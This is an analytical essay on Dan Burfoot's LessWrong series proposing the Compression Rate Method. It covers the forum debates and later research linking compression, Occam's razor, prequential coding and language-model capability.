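The post cited Yudkowsky's essays "Einstein's Arrogance", "Changing the Definition of Science" and "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?". In "Einstein's Arrogance", Yudkowsky argued that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence for general relativity before anyone tested it, because picking one theory out of so many possible ones takes evidence. "The Dilemma" was about two interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same results in practice. Yudkowsky thought the many-worlds interpretation was simpler, because its rival adds a law by which a quantum state "collapses" when someone measures it. He argued that Bayes' rule with a simplicity prior favours many worlds, but that scientists by custom require a new successful prediction first.

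Dan_Burfoot had called this a "false dichotomy" in an earlier comment. He wrote that science has always traded a theory's ability to explain the data against its compactness. Somebody could easily construct an astrology that explained the weather, the fates of lovers and violence in the Middle East, but it would not be compact. He concluded that once compactness counts, "Science and Bayes are one and the same."

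This is right as an account of ideal reasoning. Two theories that make the same predictions compress a database to the same size, so the theory with the shorter program ranks higher under the CRM, as Yudkowsky wanted. But a law of collapse might add only a few hundred or a few thousand bits to a program, and a change of programming language could easily reverse such a small difference. Burfoot's defence of the method's objectivity holds only when the difference in size is large, so the CRM would not settle the case that prompted Yudkowsky's essay.

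### The dispute over originality

Several commenters objected that the post only restated MML. One complained that Burfoot had now used more than 5,000 words to say nothing new. Another called it an excellent introduction but advised him to admit at the start that the ideas were standard. Burfoot said in a closing note that the post was "not Highly Original", and he added a warning at the top for readers who already knew MML. One reader found the one-sentence summary there sufficient and upvoted the post without reading the rest.

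The critics were right about the principle, and Burfoot hardly disputed it. He added a procedure that lets anyone check a result by running the program, measuring the files and confirming that the decoded data match the original. Mahoney and Hutter already ran similar text-compression contests, so anything new had to come from the applications Burfoot promised for later posts.

One commenter pointed out that traditional science already uses Occam's razor, though another replied that it does so only implicitly. *science as compression* (2016), a blog review of Burfoot's draft book, makes a similar point about the whole project: the CRM and the standard account of science give mostly equivalent results, but the CRM offers a better perspective.

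### Adding or multiplying the two lengths

A more technical objection was that adding the length of the theory to the length of the encoded data unduly favors moderately complex theories of very complex data. The commenter suggested multiplying the two lengths instead. Someone replied that an author can always move part of the theory into the data file, which changes the product but not the sum.

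The reply is correct, as Sophie's numbers show. If her compressor is a million bits long, multiplying its length by that of the encoded data gives 3.3 × 10¹⁵. A trivial 1,000-bit program that just copies the database gives 8.7 × 10¹⁴, which is lower, so the multiplication rule ranks having no theory above Sophie's theory. Adding the lengths also has a justification that multiplying them lacks, since adding code lengths is the same as multiplying probabilities in Bayes' rule.

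### Combined models and the case for simplicity

Another commenter questioned whether the simplest theory that fits the data is the most likely to be correct. The commenter wrote that this is a factual claim about the world and may be false, because combinations of models can predict better than the simplest one. In bagging, for example, a programmer trains many models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. In boosting, the programmer trains each new model with extra weight on the cases that earlier models got wrong.

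Burfoot replied that most machine learning research supported the claim. Every method he knew for preventing overfitting limited or penalized complexity, and he asked for a theorem about prediction on new data that didn't rely on such a limit or penalty.

His reply does not establish that simple theories are more likely to be true. It establishes at most that learners need some restraint. Nor did he need the stronger claim, because the CRM selects the lowest total and a combination of models can have it. In fact the Bayesian reasoning behind the CRM favours combination. Weight each theory T by its prior and add up the probabilities that all of them give to the data D. For every single theory T_j,

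−log₂ ∑ P(T) P(D | T) ≤ −log₂ P(T_j) − log₂ P(D | T_j),

because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The mixture never compresses worse than the best single theory together with its description. A scientist who wants the best predictions should therefore keep several theories, even if one of them has the best score.

The commenter preferred a defence of simplicity by the philosopher Kevin Kelly. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a LessWrong post, introduces it as a game in which Nature picks a law and Science must eventually settle on it. Suppose the law is the number of kinds of particle, and three kinds have appeared. A scientist who guesses four may wait forever for the fourth, so must at some point retreat to three. If the fourth kind then appears, the scientist has to change again. Someone who always guesses the number seen so far avoids the extra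 retreat. *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Mayo-Wilson and Kelly, 2010) extended the result to scientists who choose theories partly at random. The argument does not assume that the world is simple. But the CRM needs a rule for how much better a more complex theory must fit the data to be preferred, and the argument doesn't provide one.

Learning theory, the mathematical study of when success on past data carries over to new data, comes closer to what Burfoot asked for. Suppose a learner has N candidate rules. The chance that some rule with a true error rate above ε fits n random examples perfectly is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules and an error rate of 10%, about 700 examples bring this below 1%. The bound covers programs of exactly 100 bits, because there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, but it also covers any other set of 2¹⁰⁰ rules chosen before seeing the examples,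 however long the rules are. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, and asks why preferring simple theories should work better than preferring those whose statement has the fewest letter e's.

Philosophers still disagree about the answer. Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory supports "Anti-Occam" methods, which favour the most complex hypotheses, equally well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, replied that he had omitted conditions that rule such methods out. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam’s Razor*, makes the more modest claim that anyone who wants learning theory's guarantees has to give up some fit to the data for simplicity. That is enough for the CRM, which was meant to find theories that predict well.

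### Very large neural networks

Sophie regards her rival's tens of thousands of parameters as an aesthetic flaw. Language models have billions, and the CRM counts them against the model. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the predictions of language models to compress data, including the billion bytes of Wikipedia text from Mahoney's benchmark. They compared language models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla with common compression programs such as gzip, and reported the results both with and without counting the model's size.

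| Compressor | Encoded text, share of original | With parameters included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008% |

If its parameters aren't counted, Chinchilla wins easily, and it also beat standard formats on images and speech, although its developers had trained it mainly on text. Including them makes the total about 140 times the size of the original file. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the best methods can store each parameter in four bits or fewer with little loss, but at four bits Chinchilla's parameters would still take up 35 gigabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the original text.

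A gigabyte is too little text for Chinchilla's better compression to make up for the size of the model, so this result does not show that Chinchilla is a bad theory of English. At the same rates of compression, it would overtake gzip on about 580 gigabytes. Developers train language models on far more text than that. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes tens of terabytes of text going into models measured in gigabytes.

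The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how much a network has learned. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), Bartlett showed that performance on new data can depend on the size of a network's weights (its parameters) rather than their number. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles found that oversized networks predicted well if training stopped early. Burfoot could have counted both small weights and early stopping as limits on complexity, though neither is a count of parameters. Small weights are not a complete safeguard either. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even a tiny weight can "smuggle" in information through its many digits, and instead penalizes the length of the network's full description.

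*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains how a huge network can have a short description. Often many settings of the weights give nearly the same predictions, and the sender needs to identify only one. If one setting in 1,024 is good enough, ten bits can suffice to specify it, however many weights the network has.

### Coding that learns as it goes

A sender can also avoid transmitting the parameters altogether. In prequential coding, whose name combines "predictive" and "sequential", the sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first item with the model's initial prediction. Both then train their copies on that item, and the sender encodes the next one with the updated model. The total is

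L = ∑ −log₂ P_{i−1}(x_i),

where P_{i−1} is the model after training on the first i − 1 items. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the method to the statistician Philip Dawid's work in 1984. The receiver ends up with the trained model without ever receiving its parameters, because both sides have made the same updates.

The record of 900 dry days and 100 wet ones shows the saving. If the forecaster starts at 50% and sets each day's chance of being dry to (dry days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2), the whole record takes about 474 bits, whatever order the days come in. A forecaster who knew the 90% rate in advance would need 469 bits, and one who used ten more bits to state it would need 479.

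Burfoot's rule already allows this method, since the program only has to contain the untrained model and the training procedure. Fabrice Bellard's neural-network compressor NNCP works this way. It reduced the billion bytes of Wikipedia text to about 107 million bytes, including the program, as the CRM requires. That is nearly as small as Chinchilla's output, not counting Chinchilla's parameters.

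Prequential coding also gives a way to estimate how much a model has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) subtracts the code length of the data under the final model from the prequential total. The estimate is rough, and the paper presents it as a heuristic. For the weather record, the difference is about 5 bits, the extra code length needed because the rate had to be learned from the data. On a graph of prediction error during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) concludes that a model that is simple by this measure can be learned from few examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the same difference "regret" and expects it to be positive or zero under any reasonable training procedure, because the final model has seen all the data.

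Saving bits this way takes more computing time, because the receiver has to repeat the whole training run to decode the file. The CRM does not count this time. When a LessWrong commenter objected that the best compressor might need an absurd amount of computation, Burfoot accepted that researchers would have to trade accuracy for speed, and mentioned that Mahoney set a time limit. *Information Capacity* (2025) scores a language model by comparing how well it compresses text with how much computation it uses.

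Prequential coding also makes the description of a model longer than necessary, since the sender must encode every detail of the training data, including details from which the model learns nothing. *Requential Coding* avoids this by training on data that a model generates. The sender then encodes only the difference between what the generating model and the receiver's model predict. By this measure, larger networks and ensembles of networks can have shorter descriptions than smaller or single ones. The commenter's example of bagging and boosting, which combine many models, therefore need not count against simplicity.

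## The third post: large databases as a route to science and AI

In *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, Burfoot moved from how to choose between theories to what researchers could study with this method. He argued that the contents of a database determine which science is needed to compress it well. Compressing records of physics experiments requires physics, and he proposed five databases that would require knowledge of other subjects.

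Compressing images of passing cars from a camera beside a highway would require theories of hubcaps, windshields and types of car. Compressing recordings from microphones in treetops would require knowledge of bird calls and of where each species lives. A large collection of English text would require dictionaries and grammar, and Facebook's photographs would require models of faces. A database of house prices, exchange rates and unemployment claims would require economics.

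Burfoot first presented the CRM as a justification for hard science without controlled experiments. He reworded his summary after one reader pointed out that astrophysics, cosmology, evolutionary biology and geology hardly needed such a justification. Other readers then argued at length about what counts as a controlled experiment, and one of their examples matters for the economic database. If meat-eaters have more heart disease, the cause may be the meat or some third trait that meat-eaters share. Researchers can separate the two by assigning diets at random, but not by comparing compression scores. Because P(A) P(B | A) = P(B) P(A | B), a compressor that predicts disease from diet and one that predicts diet from disease can encode the same records equally well. A compression score alone therefore wouldn't show a government how a higher interest rate would affect house sales.

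Another commenter objected that newspapers help to predict share prices, although the prices don't contain the news. Someone suggested adding the newspapers to the database and counting only the extra bits that the prices then need. This works, since rival theories of share prices can use the same compressor for the newspapers. A harder problem is that a database with a vast number of bits can still contain very few independent cases. Peter McCluskey, an investor, described an example in *Book review* (2016), which covers a draft of Burfoot's book. The dot-com bubble makes his data look as if such bubbles happen every two decades, but he guesses from history books that they happen about once a century.

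### The Reusability Hypothesis

Burfoot wanted the wheel detectors and face models that researchers would build while compressing the data, since a slightly smaller file of highway video is of little use in itself. He called the assumption behind this the Reusability Hypothesis: "The abstractions useful for practical applications are also useful for compression." For example, a program that recognises people needs the concept of a face, and a compressor for Facebook's photographs should benefit from that concept too.

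Burfoot needs the converse of what this sentence literally means. Even if every useful abstraction helps with compression, most of what helps with compression might be useless for anything else. Researchers who spend years reducing file sizes need some assurance that their results will have other uses.

In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science (Draft Version)*, Burfoot (2011) repaired this by dividing the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that abstractions that correspond to something real, such as mass in physics, help with both compression and applications. The second is that the theories with the shortest codes will use real abstractions. The second part is riskier, because the shortest code might come from statistical tricks that don't correspond to anything anyone would recognise.

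The idea was already familiar for text. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), Mahoney had argued that solving text compression is equivalent to solving speech recognition, optical character recognition and translation. Burfoot extended the argument to images, sound and economic data.

### The dictionary and the car factory

Burfoot's simplest example of a reusable tool is a dictionary. He imagined a compressor that has reached the last word of the sentence "John went to the liquor store and bought a bottle of ..." and already has the word's length. With no information about English, it has to encode the word letter by letter, which takes N log₂ 26 bits for a word of N letters. With a dictionary, it only has to encode the word's position among the W words of that length, which takes log₂ W bits.

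Burfoot gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. A five-letter word takes 23.5 bits to spell out and 13.3 bits to encode as a position in a list of 10,000 words. But the list counts as part of the compressor, and storing it letter by letter takes about 235,000 bits.

| Five-letter words in the database | Spelled out | With the dictionary, including the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23,500 bits | 248,000 bits |
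| 23,000 | 541,000 bits | 541,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 23.5 million bits | 13.5 million bits |

The dictionary has therefore saved as many bits as it took to send after about 23,000 words. A careful programmer could halve that number by not encoding the order of the list, since the receiver can alphabetize it.

Burfoot insisted on large databases because they can justify large models. He compared ordinary compression research to building one car by hand, and his proposal to building ten million, which makes it worth paying for a factory first. In the accompanying paper, he applied this to images, arguing that a model a hundredth the size of the database is justified if it saves five times its own size.

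The book takes the liquor-store sentence further. A compressor can use grammar to give nouns most of the probability after "of", then use the mention of a bottle to favor liquids and the mention of the shop to favor alcoholic drinks. If the list contains 4,000 nouns, 50 liquids and eight alcoholic drinks, the number of bits needed to encode "vodka" falls to 12, then 5.6, then 3. The true saving is a little smaller, because the compressor must reserve some probability for other words, such as "salsa". Burfoot considered such schemes far beyond the language technology of 2011. Language models now routinely use context in this way to assign a probability to each possible next word. *ts_zip*, a compression program built on a language model with 169 million parameters, uses such predictions to make text files much smaller than conventional programs can.

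### PNG as a hypothesis about photographs

Since no compressor can shorten every file, one that works must rely on a correct assumption about its data. Burfoot's example was PNG, a lossless image format that relies on the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar values. It can store the brightness values 120, 121, 121 and 119 as 120 followed by the differences +1, 0 and −2. Small differences are so common in photographs that they can have short codes. The method fails on an image of random pixels because small differences are less common there. Burfoot said that PNG makes ordinary images 40–50% smaller, and he counted this saving as evidence for the assumption.

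He regarded this assumption as basic and obvious, and wanted researchers to test more sophisticated ones in the same way. One commenter replied that a designer who knows only that data usually come from short programs can compress well while "ignoring the real world completely". Burfoot offered to bet against this. The commenter was right in principle, since a search through all short programs would eventually find any regularity that a short program can express. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, so a practical compressor needs either a designer who has studied the data or a way of learning from them.

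### The missing example

The harshest commenter accused Burfoot of "sheer repetitive drudgery" and asked how many chapters readers would have to wait for a case in which the CRM had advanced research. Burfoot asked whether the commenter found his idea for linguistics uninteresting or didn't believe it would work. The commenter didn't believe it would work, and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could code the major theories of linguistics as compressors in a way that satisfied their proponents.

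The post already contained a reply of sorts, that a theory nobody can turn into a compressor is probably not scientific. That conclusion is hasty, because many linguists study which sentences are grammatical, while a compressor requires estimates of how probable sentences are.

The book suggests how to connect the two. Take any model of English sentences, remove the probability it gives to sentences that break a rule, such as those without a verb, and share this out among the rest. If the model had wasted a fraction q of its probability on such sentences, every other sentence becomes

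log₂ [1 / (1 − q)] bits

shorter. So a linguist can score a rule of grammar, but the gain may be small. If q is one half, the rule saves one bit per sentence. By Shannon's estimate, a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits, so even a rule that excludes half of what the model allowed would improve the score by only about 1%. A list of stock phrases might do better.

Neither of the longer texts supplies the missing example. The paper sets out a research plan but reports no compression results. The book includes a small demonstration with two models of English spelling, and the model that generates more convincing words also compresses better. The book's best outside evidence comes from speech recognition, where better language models had reduced errors, though with diminishing returns. Burfoot conceded that there was "as yet no concrete evidence" that the hypothesis would hold for his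 kind of research.

Two later forum comments link to *Significance of Compression Rate Method*, one from July 2010 on the post "Forager Anthropology" and one from February 2011 on a post about judging the academic mainstream in unfamiliar fields.

### Pixel noise and lossy compression

Some commenters doubted that knowing about cars would help compress video of them. One argued that a thousand pictures of the same person would all differ, because images contain so much static. Others replied that the compressor could store a three-dimensional model and a list of corrections, and that the corrections would take less space than the original pixels.

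A good model can save space without ever predicting a picture exactly, and the saving depends on the size of its errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ brightness levels, each correction takes about log₂(4.13σ) bits. Errors of about 8 levels need 5 bits per pixel and errors of about 2 levels need 3 bits, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed pixel. Each halving of the error saves another bit, until the errors are close to a single level.

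Noise is a more serious problem for choosing what to study. Suppose a video has a million pixels per frame, 25 frames per second and 2 bits of camera noise in every pixel. The noise takes up 50 million bits per second, while the make, colour, position and speed of a car might take 200 bits. Knowing these facts also saves bits by helping to predict the car's pixels, but simple motion tracking may already have achieved most of that saving. A researcher who found a way to encode the noise in 1% fewer bits would save 500,000 bits per second without learning anything about cars.

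One commenter warned that if funders used the CRM, researchers would spend at least the first few years on generic compression methods and do little for AI. The commenter also doubted the claim that a human-level explanation of a picture could improve its lossless compression at all. Burfoot called that claim "the key assumption". He did not expect the method to work at first on arbitrary images, but thought it would work on the highway video, where most of the variation comes from cars.

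Another commenter preferred to judge theories by lossy compression, which can discard whatever is irrelevant to a given purpose. The commenter complained that lossless scoring counts JPEG as doing no compression, although it can reduce a file by 90%. Someone answered that the score could add the bits needed to restore the original image exactly, or only those needed to restore an image that a person would not remember differently. The second option is closer to what most users want, but it requires human judges, and Burfoot wanted to take people out of the evaluation. McCluskey accepted lossless compression as the right way to compare theories, but wanted something more like lossy compression for explaining them to people.

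Later evidence on images favours the critics. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024), Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun separated small photographs into components. A classifier given only the components that account for 90% of the variation in pixel values reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the components that account for the last 20% reached 55%. This suggests that a system can reproduce most of a picture while missing much of what identifies the objects in it, although variation is not the same as code length.

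### Computer vision as compression

One commenter accepted the mathematics but thought that people who want machine vision would do better to work on it directly. The reply was that machine vision had terrible evaluation methods and that almost all of its tasks were forms of image compression. Burfoot's paper makes the same argument.

The first claim had some support. The paper cites a survey of 23 articles on edge detection published between 1992 and 1998, none of which tested its method against correct answers for real images. To produce such answers, a person had to spend three to four hours marking the edges in a single image of 512 by 512 pixels, which a compression score does not require.

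For the second claim, Burfoot borrowed an example from the mathematician David Mumford. Two cameras side by side see the same scene, but nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones. Stereo matching is the task of finding this shift, or disparity, for each pixel, which shows how far away things are. Mumford's compressor sends the left image, then the disparities, and then corrections to the right image that they predict. If a raw pixel takes d bits, a disparity e bits and a correction f bits, the method saves space whenever

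e + f < d.

This test is too easy, because PNG can shorten the right image without using the left one. Suppose PNG reduces the right image from 8 bits per pixel to 4.5. Disparity changes slowly across a surface, so encoding it might take only 0.3 bits per pixel, and the corrections might take 3.2. The total is 3.5 bits per pixel, which saves a million bits over PNG on a million-pixel image. Better matching reduces the corrections further, so researchers could rank matching programs on any pair of photographs. In 1999, the vision researcher Richard Szeliski had similarly suggested testing programs by how well they predict an unseen view.

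The paper treats vision in general as the reverse of computer graphics. A graphics program G turns a scene description D into an image, and a correction C makes up the difference from the real image:

I = G(D) + C.

The best description is the one for which D and C together take the fewest bits. Burfoot noticed that a crude language for describing scenes may yield shorter codes than a realistic one if programs can more easily produce good descriptions in it. In that case, the shortest code researchers can achieve would use the less realistic abstractions, contrary to the second part of the Reusability Hypothesis.

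Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing the hypothesis on images in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020). They trained networks to predict pictures pixel by pixel, without labels. A simple classifier that used the best network's internal features identified objects in a standard set of small photographs with 96.3% accuracy, better than a strong network trained on labels. The features generally improved as the predictions did, which supports Burfoot's hypothesis. But among networks that predicted equally well, the larger ones had better features, so the compression score alone did not determine how useful a network was.

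Predicting every pixel also took so much computation that Chen and colleagues had to shrink their images to at most 64 pixels on a side. Some of the strongest later vision systems avoided this problem. In 2025 Meta introduced DINOv3, which learned from 1.7 billion images without labels, largely by matching its descriptions of different views of the same picture, so it did not have to reproduce the pixels. Burfoot was right that vision systems could learn without labels, but they did not need lossless compression.

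### Compression and ability in language models

The hypothesis has done better with text. In the book, Burfoot predicted that a small community of researchers who did nothing but compress English would get results "dramatically superior" to those of traditional methods when they reused their best theory for parsing, translation and working out which sense of a word a writer intends. If the theory proved useless for anything else, he wrote, the idea "should be abandoned".

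Language models are close to what he described, although their developers were not a small group on the margins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, was among the winners for most language pairs in the main annual machine translation contest in 2024. Its developer, Anthropic, had trained it further after the text-prediction stage, so its success can't be attributed to prediction alone.

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured the connection more directly in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They calculated how many bits per character each of about 30 public language models needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They used recent texts to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 sets of test questions covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.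 In each of the three areas the correlation was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher.

This is strong evidence that better compression and higher scores go together, but it doesn't establish that the compression causes the scores. A developer with more data and computing power can improve both. Huang and colleagues also left out the size of the models, which the CRM would count. They tested only models trained just to predict text, because further training usually makes a model worse at compressing ordinary text.

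That further training can break the link between compression and ability. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a model with a billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 3 trillion. The longer-trained version was better at first, but after both had been trained to follow instructions, it scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. Conversely, reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics without rewarding it for predicting text.

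### What Burfoot foresaw

Burfoot's claim to credit, made as DanB after the news of GPT-3, is fair with regard to learning from raw data. His 2010 paper quoted an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about why labels are not enough. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories gives a model at most 10 bits of information. A model that must account for the whole image receives as many bits as it takes to describe the image, so it can have many more parameters without overfitting.

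Burfoot did not foresee how researchers would obtain such models. In his highway plan, researchers first write a program that tracks moving pixels, then a wheel detector, then separate modules for the Honda Civic, the Nissan Altima and other cars. He suggested that a learning algorithm might eventually discover the types of car, and called such automated methods "in some sense the real goal", but he postponed them until researchers understood more. In the book he expected language researchers to need models with fewer parameters than the word-counting methods of the time. GPT-3 succeeded with 175 billion parameters and no hand-written grammar rules.

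One commenter on the third post came closer, pointing to Hinton's autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reduce data to a short code and then rebuild the data from it. The commenter wrote that researchers did not have to decide which features to look for, because they could "develop features that compress the original information well", and that these features turned out to be very good for sorting things into categories. Another reader corrected this, noting that a network trained only to make its code as simple as possible would give the same output for every input, so its training must also require the code to preserve information about the data.
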